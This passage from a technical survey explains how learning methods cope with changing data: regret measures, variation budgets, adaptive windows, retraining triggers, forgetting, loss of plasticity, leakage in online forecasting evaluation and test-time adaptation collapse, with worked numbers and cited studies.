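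Fixed share has a higher loss than exponential weights when the better predictor stays the same. Suppose the forecaster follows each predictor with a probability equal to its weight. If A stayed the better predictor for 1,000 rounds, the expected total loss would be less than 2 with exponential weights and about 14 with fixed share, because fixed share would always keep 1.3% of the weight on B. A larger α would shorten the recovery after a swap but increase the loss when there is no swap.

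### Static and dynamic regret

Whether exponential weights did badly in the swap example depends on the comparison. Static regret compares the forecaster's total loss with that of the best single choice for the whole period. Dynamic regret, which Chen and colleagues used for bandit problems, compares it with the best choice in every round. If f_t(x) is the loss from choosing x in round t, and x_t is the actual choice, then

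static regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)
dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ min_x f_t(x)

Over the 100 rounds with the swap in the middle, either predictor alone has a total loss of 50, while a forecaster who switched at the right moment would lose nothing:

| Method | Expected total loss | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 11.1 | −38.9 | 11.1 |

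Exponential weights did almost perfectly as measured by static regret, which compares a method only with the best fixed choice. Similarly, a fixed network that performs as well as any fixed network could may still do far worse than one that adapts.

Switching regret lies between the two. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) defines it as the extra loss compared with the best sequence of predictors that changes at most m times, so m = 0 gives static regret. The added difficulty of this comparison can be calculated for logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that standard methods then have a static regret of at most ln N for N predictors, however many rounds there are. For ten predictors, this bound is about 2.3.

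If the best predictor changes five times in 1,000 rounds, Herbster and Warmuth's regret bound for fixed share is about 45, provided α matches the actual frequency of changes. Most of this, about 31, comes from not knowing when to switch. The rest is ln 10 for the initial predictor and ln 9 for each of the five replacements. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that, for a fixed number of changes, the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

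α still has to be set, and Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune it automatically. The additional loss is the same as for learning the bias of a coin from its tosses, but the method's memory use grows with the number of rounds.

### The price of a changing target

Not every change replaces one good predictor with another. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure change by how far the loss functions themselves move. They add up the largest difference between successive functions,

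Σ max_x |f_t(x) − f_(t−1)(x)| ≤ V

and call the limit V the variation budget. It covers one large jump, several smaller ones or continuous drift. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, they found how fast the lowest dynamic regret that any method can guarantee grows with V and the number of rounds T:

| Losses | Feedback | Nothing changes | Budget V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy slope of the loss | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
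| Strongly convex | Noisy slope of the loss | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy value of the loss | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |

Strongly convex losses curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as squared error does when the inputs vary enough. The rates leave out constants, so they show how regret grows but not its exact size.

The method that achieves these rates runs an ordinary online algorithm with low static regret and restarts it every B rounds. In the convex case, this algorithm has a static regret of about √B in each batch of B rounds, which adds up to T/√B over all T/B batches. The best fixed choice for a batch can also do worse than the best choice for each round, and Besbes and colleagues show that this adds at most 2BV to the total regret. Longer batches reduce the first term but increase the second. The two are of the same order when B is about (T/V)^(2/3), which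 gives the rate V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

With T = 10,000 and V = 10, the best batch is about 100 rounds long and the regret is on the order of 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If V rises in proportion to T, the loss per round stays constant, as in the bound of Chen and colleagues, and Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. V rises this way in the seller's random walk, because b moves by about 0.08 on an average day for as long as the seller keeps records. The Kalman filter's error therefore settles at 0.105 instead of approaching zero.

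### Why no method can follow arbitrarily fast change

As an extreme case, suppose a fair coin toss sets b to 1 or −1 every day. Earlier readings contain no information about tomorrow's toss, so the best estimate is 0 and its squared error is 1, however large or well trained the network is.

The lower bound of Besbes and colleagues rests on a slower version of the coin toss. Divide the T rounds into blocks of H rounds, and toss a coin at the start of each block to choose between two slightly different loss functions. With noise of variance 1, an average of H readings has a standard error of 1/√H. If the two functions differ by only about that much, the learner can't reliably tell which one applies before the block ends. The rest is arithmetic, again without constants:

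1. Guessing wrong costs about 1/√H per round, so the total loss is about T/√H.
2. Each change uses up about 1/√H of the variation budget. With T/H blocks, the total is T/H^(3/2).
3. Setting this total equal to V gives H = (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss is V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

The restarting method achieves this rate, so a better method could improve only the constants. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses the same construction for bandit problems in which the expected reward is linear in d unknown coefficients. Its lower bound has an additional factor of d^(2/3), so multiplying the number of coefficients by eight multiplies the bound by four.

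For the random walk, the formula for v gives the limit exactly. With r = 1:

| Variance of each step, q | Lowest possible error | Gain K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the best filter relies almost entirely on the latest reading, and nearly all of its error comes from the next step, which hasn't happened yet.

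These limits apply when the past does not help predict the changes. If b alternated between 1 and −1 every day, the variation would also be proportional to T, but a network trained on such sequences could forecast b perfectly. The lower bounds show only that every method does badly on some sequences within the budget. Real changes are often more regular than the worst case, so training on past changes can help.

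### Choosing the memory length from the data

The formulas for the best window, step size and batch length require the rate of change, which developers rarely know in advance. More recent methods choose the memory length from the data. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) presents a method that achieves the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate, plus a term of order √T, without knowing V, even though the learner observes only a noisy loss for each choice it makes.

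Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solve the related problem of keeping a learner's error low on the current distribution. Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ per step and the class of classifiers has VC dimension ν, a standard measure of flexibility. Training on a window of the last n examples gives a sampling error of about √(ν/n) and a drift error of at most about nΔ. The best n is about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error of about (νΔ)^(1/3) is the lowest that any method can guarantee, apart from constants. With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 1,000 examples, and the sampling and drift errors are each about 0.1. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to about 250 examples and the error would double.

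Without Δ, the learner cannot calculate the drift error, and it has only one example from the current distribution from which to estimate it. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid the estimate by testing whether a longer window would help:

1. Start with the newest example, n = 1.
2. Calculate averages over the last n examples and over the last 2n. For a class of functions, take the function for which the two averages differ most.
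3. If they differ by at most 4S(n), where S(n) is a bound on the sampling error, double n and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop and use the last n examples.

If the difference is small, the additional examples reduce sampling error more than they could increase the error from drift. If it is large, the distribution must have changed noticeably within the last 2n examples, so longer windows are risky. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best error bound that any window length gives. If the distribution has not changed, the window grows to cover at least half the data, and the guarantee is almost as good as it would be if the learner had been given this information from the start.

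The constant factor matters in practice because the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21. The test is also cautious. The slope that reversed from 1 to −1 after 100 examples illustrates this, with noise of variance 1 added to the targets and S(n) set to 1/√n, which is lower than the proof requires. Eight examples after the reversal, ignoring the noise, the slope averages −1 over the last 8 examples and 0 over the last 16. The difference of 1 is below the threshold of 4/√8 = 1.41, so the window keeps doubling to 64 examples and the estimate is 0.75, which has the wrong sign. After 32 new examples, the threshold is 0.71 and the method keeps only those 32. A forgetting factor of 0.9 gave the right sign after only 7 examples, as shown earlier, though that estimate stays noisy.

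A tighter bound on the sampling error lets a method detect a change sooner. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) calculates such bounds from the data when estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. Earlier methods needed the number of possible outcomes to be fixed and known in advance. The new method also works when new outcomes appear over time, such as a previously unrecorded type of fraud.

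## Continuing to train a deep network on new labelled data

An adaptive filter corrects its few coefficients after every observation. Developers can do the same with a deep network after every new labelled example. But the network may have millions of weights, and each update takes computing time and can make the network worse at something it did well before. Many developers therefore retrain only occasionally and leave the weights fixed in between.

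### Dates, alarms and constant updates

Developers can retrain on fixed dates, retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, or update the weights on every new example:

| | What it needs | Delay once labels arrive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Enough recent labelled data | Up to one full interval | A training run each time, even if nothing has changed |
| Alarm | A steady supply of labels to monitor | Time to detect the change, collect new examples and retrain | False alarms and missed changes |
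| Every example | Labels and a safe way to change a network in use | None for the first correction, many steps for the rest | Constant computation and noisy updates |

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared several detectors as triggers for retraining. One of them, FHDDM, monitors the network's accuracy and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to fall below its expected value. It works as follows:

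1. Record 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, and keep the last n results.
2. Calculate the accuracy p over these n results, and remember the highest value so far, p_max.
3. Calculate the threshold ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If the true accuracy stays constant, a given window falls short of it by ε or more with probability at most δ.
4. If p_max − p reaches ε, raise the alarm and start again with an empty window.

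With n = 200 and δ = 0.001, the threshold is 0.131. If the network's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, each new result lowers the average in the window by about 0.001, so the alarm comes after about 132 results. If the accuracy drops only to 80%, the window settles about 0.1 below its old level and there is usually no alarm. A window of 1,000 results averages out more noise, which lowers the threshold to 0.059 and allows it to detect the smaller drop after about 588 results. But it responds more slowly to the larger drop, taking 294 results instead of 132.

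The chance of a false alarm over a long run isn't δ, because the detector repeats its test after every result and always compares with the window that has had the highest accuracy so far, which may be partly luck. The detector also can't detect a change that leaves the network's accuracy the same but would let a retrained network do better.

### Late labels delay every response

Suppose the network makes 100 predictions a day and the correct answers take 30 days to arrive. If its accuracy drops from 90% to 70% on day 0, the labels arriving that day are for predictions made 30 days earlier, before the drop. The first label for a prediction made after the drop arrives on day 30, and the detector with the window of 200 raises its alarm on day 31 or 32. If retraining needs 1,000 labelled examples from after the drop, it can't start before day 40.

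Updating on every example doesn't help during the first 30 days either, because all the labelled data still show the old relation. Retraining on day 20 is wasted for the same reason. By day 30 the network has made about 600 more mistakes than it would have made if the relation hadn't changed, however the developer chose to update it.

Some methods learn from the newest inputs before their labels arrive. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, tested leading methods of this kind and found that none of them beat plain training on the late labels. Their own method picks out old labelled examples that resemble the newest inputs and trains on those, which recovered the accuracy of training without a delay. This should work when the inputs reveal what has changed. It would not work for the reversed proxy, because the inputs look the same before and after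 the reversal, so the most similar old examples would still have the wrong labels.

### Is retraining worth the cost?

A detector can tell a developer that something has changed, but not whether retraining is worth the money. Regol and colleagues put both costs into one sum:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If retraining costs €10,000, each mistake costs €5, and there are 20,000 predictions per period, α is 0.1. Retraining then saves money if it lowers the error rate by five percentage points for more than two periods.

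They also derive a value of α above which retraining is never worthwhile. If training on one more period of data never changes the error rate by more than L, this limit over T periods is (T − 1)²L. With eight periods and an L of half a percentage point, it is about 0.25.

Their own method fits a simple regression to the accuracy of past models on later data. It uses this to forecast how the current model and a retrained one would do, and retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower that way. These are the average results on a dataset of Australian electricity prices, where the task was to predict whether the price would rise or fall:

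| Method | Retrainings (α = 0.1) | Total cost (α = 0.1) | Retrainings (α = 0.9) | Total cost (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule with hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN detector, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |

Regol and colleagues criticise detectors for retraining far too often when retraining is expensive. The right half of the table supports this, but in the left half ADWIN retrained far too rarely. Both problems arise because the detector does not use α.

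This is limited evidence about deep networks, because most of the experiments used XGBoost. The exception was a set of wildlife photographs, for which the researchers trained a linear layer on top of a pretrained image network. On the photographs, the forecasting method scored 3.05 over a range of retraining costs (lower is better), compared with 3.74 for the best alternative and 2.50 with hindsight. These scores come from only three trials.

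*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests a simpler rule, which is to retrain when

P(shift) > (cost of an unnecessary retraining) / (cost of missing a shift)

If missing a shift causes five times as much loss as retraining unnecessarily, a 20% probability of a shift is enough to justify retraining. The developer can raise their estimate of this probability around a product launch or a price change, and require stronger evidence in quiet periods. The rule assumes that retraining removes most of the loss from a shift. This may not be true yet when labels arrive late, even if the developer is certain that a shift has happened.

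### Which weights need to change

A developer can retrain only the last layer of a network. This layer usually computes a weighted sum of the features from the layer before it, vᵀφ(x), so the developer can keep the features φ and refit only v. For squared error, this is the linear regression from earlier with φ(x) in place of x. It is fast and needs fewer examples than refitting the whole network. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula for the added error, dσ²/(m − d − 1), refitting a last layer with 50 features takes about 550 examples to bring the added error down to 0.1 when the noise has variance 1.

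Whether this is enough depends on what the features contain. Let a and b be independent inputs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be a + b. Here are two networks that both predict it perfectly:

- The first has the features a and b, and adds them.
- The second has the features r(a + b) and r(−a − b), where r is the rectifier, and subtracts the second from the first.

Suppose the target changes to the product ab. In the first network, neither feature is correlated with the new target, so the best last layer always predicts zero and has an error of 1. In the second network, adding the two features and subtracting 1 gives ab exactly. The two networks would get the same score on any held-out set of the old data, but only the second can adapt by retraining its last layer.

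*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that a network that relies on a shortcut can be corrected by retraining only its last layer, because ordinary training already learns the stable features well enough and merely gives them too little weight. Its method, deep feature reweighting, retrains that layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common, so that, for example, waterbirds appear on land as often as on water.

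Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* It could improve accuracy in the worst group, but the retrained networks were still susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a feature can mix the shortcut with the stable cue, and then no choice of v can use one without the other.

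Sometimes the last layer is the wrong one to change. If the thermometer starts to read two degrees too high and the first layer computes r(wx + c), replacing c with c − 2w cancels the error, and the later layers can stay as they are. A refitted last layer would instead have to compensate for distorted features.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found a similar pattern in seven real-world tasks. Training only a well-chosen subset of layers matched or outperformed common fine-tuning methods. The best subset depended on the shift, and for corrupted images it was the first few layers. Lee and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised two-layer network, training the first layer alone can beat training both. Their explanation is that changing more weights on a small dataset can erase useful information from the original training.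 A developer still needs labelled examples from the new distribution to find out which layers to train.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When training on new data erases what a network learned before, this is called catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even when one set of weights would fit both the old and the new data. Suppose a model predicts w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, and every old example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. Training has settled on w = (0.5, 0.5), which fits perfectly. The new examples have inputs (1, 0) and target 0. Since x_2 is 0 in all of them, training on them changes only w_1, which falls to 0. The model now predicts 0.5 for the old inputs instead of 1.

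The weights (0, 1) would have fitted both kinds of example, but the new data did not favour them. If the developer mixes old examples into the training data, a method called replay, the weights move to (0, 1).

Forgetting is useful when a relation has ended for good, because the network should stop using it. Replaying old examples would slow this down. Forgetting does harm when the old regime returns, or when the new data cover only part of what the network has to do.

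### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which is called loss of plasticity. This is a separate failure from forgetting, which researchers measure by testing the network on old tasks. To measure plasticity, they train the network on a new task and check whether it learns as well as it once did, or as well as a new network.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on a sequence of tasks using ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 other images of the same two classes. It then moved on to a new pair of classes, keeping all its weights except those of its two output units, which the researchers reset to zero. The pairs were random,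 so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The network never had to remember an old task, so forgetting cannot explain any decline.

On early tasks, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below a linear network's, whatever the step size. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier preprint, reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

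A second experiment is closer to the choice developers face between continuing to train a network and starting again. An 18-layer image network first trained on five classes from another image collection, CIFAR-100, and then on five more at each stage until it had all 100. It kept training on the earlier classes as well. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from random weights on the same data. The continued network was better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

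Dohare and colleagues also found that many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning that they almost always output zero. If the weights shift so far that a rectifier unit's input is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights no longer affect the loss, so training cannot reactivate it. Other units had become so similar to each other that they added little.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few units during ordinary training:

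1. After each update, calculate every hidden unit's contribution, which is the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. Keep a running average of this as the unit's utility.
2. Consider only units older than a set age, so that new ones have time to become useful.
3. At a very low rate, pick the unit with the lowest utility and give it new random incoming weights.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the predictions.

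In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. This completely removed the loss of plasticity, and the method also performed best on the ImageNet tasks.

The paper's abstract claims that only methods that keep adding random variation can maintain plasticity indefinitely, which is stronger than the paper's results support. With L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights that has no random component, the network kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. But L2 regularisation isn't reliable, because the CIFAR-100 network also used it and still lost plasticity. The researchers also chose each remedy's settings by its average accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks, which a developer couldn't know in advance.

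### Disputed causes and gradual change

Later work has reproduced the symptoms in other networks. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) trained four kinds of network, including a transformer for images, on a sequence of 40 tasks with five classes each. Accuracy on the training data fell as the share of dead or duplicate units rose, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

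*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) instead attributes loss of plasticity to the loss function becoming almost flat in most directions. It repeats the ImageNet design over 2,000 tasks but doesn't reset the output units. This is a fairer test because, as Dohare and colleagues point out, resetting them reveals task changes to the learning system. *FIRE* (2026) lists further warning signs from earlier studies, such as growing weights and features that become redundant. According to *AltNet* (2025), which deals with reinforcement learning, the precise cause is still unknown and no proposed explanation holds across all settings.

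Some remedies for plasticity loss reset part of the network or move all its weights partway back towards their starting values, while others penalise weights that move too far from those values. *FIRE* notes that linear networks don't lose plasticity, and that some recent methods use this property.

It is less clear how much of this matters for a network that follows a slowly drifting relation. In the ImageNet experiment, the task changed abruptly and completely 2,000 times, and the network went through about six million updates. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that existing research assumes such abrupt changes, and reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the environment changes gradually. Blending one task into the next reduced the loss of plasticity even when the tasks were quite different. However, the CIFAR-100 network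 fell behind after only about eight stages, even though most of its data stayed the same from one stage to the next. A developer who keeps training the same network for years can check for this loss by occasionally training a new one on the same data and comparing the two.

### FSNet, a forecaster that updates at every step

Time series seem well suited to constant updating because later observations supply the labels. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents FSNet, which was designed for this purpose and adds two parts to each layer of a convolutional forecaster.

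The first part, an adapter, speeds up learning. It keeps a running average of the layer's recent gradients g (the directions in which the layer's weights should move to lower the loss):

ĝ ← γĝ + (1 − γ)g

A small trained function uses this average to compute multipliers for the layer's weights and outputs. A layer that has recently made consistent errors can therefore change its behaviour much faster than ordinary weight updates would allow.

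The second part is a memory of 32 earlier sets of multipliers. FSNet compares a short-term average of the gradients with a longer-term one. If the two point in nearly opposite directions, the data has probably changed, so FSNet retrieves the two most relevant sets from memory and blends them with the current multipliers. This way, the layer doesn't have to relearn everything when an old regime returns.

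Pham and colleagues tested these parts on an artificial series in which each value depended on the one before it and the strength of this dependency changed abruptly every 1,000 steps. For forecasts one step ahead, the mean squared error was 1.39 for the full system and 1.73 without the memory. A version that trained the multipliers in the ordinary way, instead of computing them from recent gradients, had an error of 3.32. On a series where the strength changed gradually, the memory made practically no difference.

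### Label leakage in online forecasting

FSNet's results for longer forecasts are less trustworthy. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, found a flaw in how researchers had evaluated FSNet and several later systems. Take forecasts that cover four steps:

1. At step 11, the network receives the true values for steps 8 to 11 and updates its weights on them.
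2. At step 12, the evaluation scores its forecast for steps 9 to 12.
3. The network has already trained on three of these four values.

When the network forecasts 48 steps, it has already trained on 47 of the values used to score it. A one-step forecast has no such overlap, so the one-step results above are not affected.

Lau and colleagues corrected the evaluation by making the network wait until all the true values for a forecast had arrived before it could learn from them. On a dataset of electricity transformer readings, FSNet's error when forecasting 24 steps ahead was 2.96, compared with the 0.69 reported by Pham and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lau and colleagues also gave the network a longer history as input.

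The corrected evaluation also shows when updating helps at all. These are the errors on the same dataset for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, and PatchTST, a transformer:

| Forecaster | Steps ahead | Fixed weights | Plain updates | Lau and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| DLinear | 24 | 2.27 | 3.04 | 1.70 |
| DLinear | 48 | 3.39 | 6.25 | 3.08 |
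| PatchTST | 1 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| PatchTST | 24 | 5.21 | 2.76 | 1.93 |
| PatchTST | 48 | 6.57 | 5.72 | 4.47 |

Plain updates helped both forecasters predict one step ahead. At 48 steps ahead, they nearly doubled DLinear's error, because each correction came 48 steps late and rested on a single recent example. Plain updates can also fail badly without any delay. On traffic data, FSNet's average error for one step ahead was about 10¹⁸, so its weights must have diverged in at least one run.

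Lau and colleagues propose a method that updates two networks at different speeds. The main network trains on random batches from a store of recent examples whose true values are all known. A small second network corrects the main network's forecasts and learns at every step. Its training target is the newest true value, followed by the main network's forecasts for the steps that haven't happened yet.

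Continued training usually beat fixed weights, but not always. Seven forecasters were tested with and without updates on data about the electricity consumption of 321 customers. A transformer with fixed weights had the lowest error at both 24 and 48 steps ahead. It read the last 96 values as input, so it could still respond to recent changes.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, found the same leak. They report that, without the leak, a model updated online can forecast worse than one that is never updated. They also criticise the usual split into training, validation and test periods, which causes the training lag that Cai and Ye measured. They avoid this lag by continuing to update the network during validation.

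### Updating language models

According to Dohare and colleagues, the usual way to incorporate a substantial amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

*TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether continued training could replace retraining from scratch with less computation. It uses 114 successive releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with up to 2.9 trillion tokens in total. The model receives the releases one at a time, in the order they were published. Separate tests based on Wikipedia, the question site Stack Exchange and software documentation measure how well the model keeps up with changes in particular fields.

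Continuing to train an existing model could require much less processing than retraining from scratch. Suppose that all releases are the same size and that each training run goes through its text once. Training a new model on everything so far after each release would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 114 = 6,555 releases' worth of text, while training only on the new text would mean processing 114. Replaying one old page for every new one would raise that to about 228, still less than a twentieth of the text processed in full retraining.

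Some replay seems necessary. Models trained only on the newest release forgot a significant amount about the older ones, and *TiC-LM* describes replay as essential for maintaining performance on them. Forgetting is clearly harmful for web text, because most of the content of older pages is still true and users still ask about it.

Evidence on whether language models also lose plasticity is only starting to appear. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study too expensive because it would require so many training runs. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment that found the effect in a single-layer language model, but with only eight artificial tasks, which may be too few to observe it reliably. The paper trains GPT-style models of several sizes on a sequence of texts in different languages, and recommends this set-up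 for causing loss of plasticity with realistic text.

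## Changing weights during use without labels

A network in use constantly receives inputs, but the correct answers may arrive months later or not at all, so several methods update the weights from the inputs alone. None of them could follow the reversed proxy. The inputs look the same before and after the reversal, so an update rule that uses only inputs produces the same weights, apart from chance, whether the correlation is 0.8 or −0.8. For any coefficient w on the proxy, the error averaged over the two cases is 1 + w², which is never below the error of 1 from ignoring the proxy.

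### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Unlabelled inputs are useful if part of the relation between inputs and target has stayed the same. Under pure covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, and the new inputs show where the network now has to be accurate.

Under label shift, the right change to the predictions can sometimes be calculated from the inputs alone. In the earlier flu example, 80% of people with flu have a cough, as do 10% of people without flu. If the share of patients with a cough rises from 13.5% to 31%, a clinic can calculate that the share with flu has risen from 5% to 30%, because 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. The clinic can then raise a coughing patient's probability of flu from 30% to 77% without testing anybody.

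But a wave of ordinary colds could also make 31% of patients cough. If flu stays at 5% and about 28% of the people without it now cough, the probability that a coughing patient has flu is only 0.04/0.31, or 13%. The clinic's unlabelled data would be the same in both cases, so it would calculate 77% in both.

Other methods train the network on an auxiliary task whose answers come with the input, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) explains that improving at such a task can help with the main one because the two tasks share internal features. This assumes that the shift has damaged those shared features. If the correct label for cats changed from "cat" to "dog", a network could get better at filling in photographs of cats and still mislabel them all.

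### Normalisation statistics and entropy

Researchers call such methods test-time adaptation. The simplest changes only the normalisation. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature a:

γ(a − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training determines γ and β. A fixed network uses values of μ and σ from the training data, while an adapting one recalculates them for each new batch of inputs. Suppose the feature is the reading of a thermometer that has started to run two degrees too high. The batch mean is also two degrees higher, so subtracting it cancels the error. But in a heatwave, the same subtraction would remove a real change in temperature that the network may need.

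Tent (test-time entropy minimisation) also changes γ and β. As Press, Schneider and colleagues explain in *RDumb* (2023), it updates them to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, H is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% each, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and 0 for complete certainty. If the network calculates p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) from a score z, the derivative of H with respect to z is −zp(1 − p). Reducing H therefore pushes positive scores up and negative scores down, whichever answer is right.

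Minimizing entropy can help if most predictions on the new inputs are still correct, since adjusting γ and β to suit the clear cases may also correct some doubtful ones. If a correlation the network relies on has reversed, it would make the network more certain of its wrong answers. The loss also doesn't prevent the network from assigning every image to the same class with certainty, since entropy is zero in that case too.

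Some methods use a teacher network, usually a slowly updated average of the adapting network's weights, to supply the missing labels. CoTTA, for example, averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of an image and trains the adapting network to match them. The averaging reduces random errors, but the teacher still has no information about the correct answers.

### Collapse over long streams

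Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test whether these methods remain stable. It applies two kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to ordinary photographs, and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. Each run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. A standard network with fixed weights has accuracies of about 34%, 17% and 2% at the three difficulty levels. Because the corruptions don't change what a photograph shows, this is covariate shift, which unlabelled adaptation should be able to handle.

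| Method | Shorter test (%) | CCC-Easy (%) | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA works like Tent but ignores predictions that are uncertain or resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. RDumb, the baseline that Press and colleagues propose, uses ETA's loss and restores all the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images.

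Recalculating μ and σ improved accuracy at every level, and errors can't accumulate because each batch starts afresh. Tent's updates do accumulate, and its accuracy fell far below that of the network with fixed weights, which Press and colleagues call collapse. ETA seemed stable on the shorter test but collapsed on two of the three CCC levels. ETA and RDumb use the same loss and learning rate, so RDumb's resets explain why it reached 38.9% accuracy on CCC-Medium while ETA reached 1.1%.

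EATA avoided collapse in this table, but not with every network. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for fixed weights and 50.2% for RDumb. RDumb scored higher than EATA on seven of nine networks and slightly lower on the other two.

The algorithm of Besbes and colleagues restarts to discard old data because the target has moved. RDumb also restarts, but it does so to discard errors that its own updates have introduced.

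### Resetting when it is needed

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each scheduled reset, and points out that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. It also finds that long-running adaptation is unstable under shifts other than corruption, such as changes in visual style, and in newer methods that use a teacher. The paper's method performs about as well as RDumb and has no reset interval to tune.

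Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when collapse seems close. Their method works as follows:

1. Average the network's class scores over the current batch and convert them to probabilities p_c.
2. Calculate the concentration Σ p_c ln p_c. With 1,000 classes, this is −6.9 if the probabilities are all equal and 0 if one class has all the probability.
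3. If the concentration exceeds its own running average, reset some layers, starting at the output. The further it exceeds the average, the more layers the method resets.

Starting at the output makes sense because, according to earlier work that Lim and colleagues cite, wrong labels corrupt the last layers first. A separate penalty pulls important weights back towards their values from before the reset. The paper reports a 44% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard, which is probably a relative gain. RDumb's accuracy there was 9.6%, so a 44% relative gain over it would be about four percentage points.

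The trigger assumes that the predictions of a network that is working well stay spread over the classes. If a wildlife camera photographs almost nothing but deer for a week, the network's predictions should be concentrated, and this method could then reset it even though it is working well. Without labels, the method cannot distinguish this case from a network that has failed.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) triggers resets with two other measures, based on the entropy of the predictions and on how far their distribution has moved. Accuracy on CCC-Medium was two to three points higher than with RDumb. But the nine runs had one million images each, and Press and colleagues used much longer runs because short ones can miss collapse.

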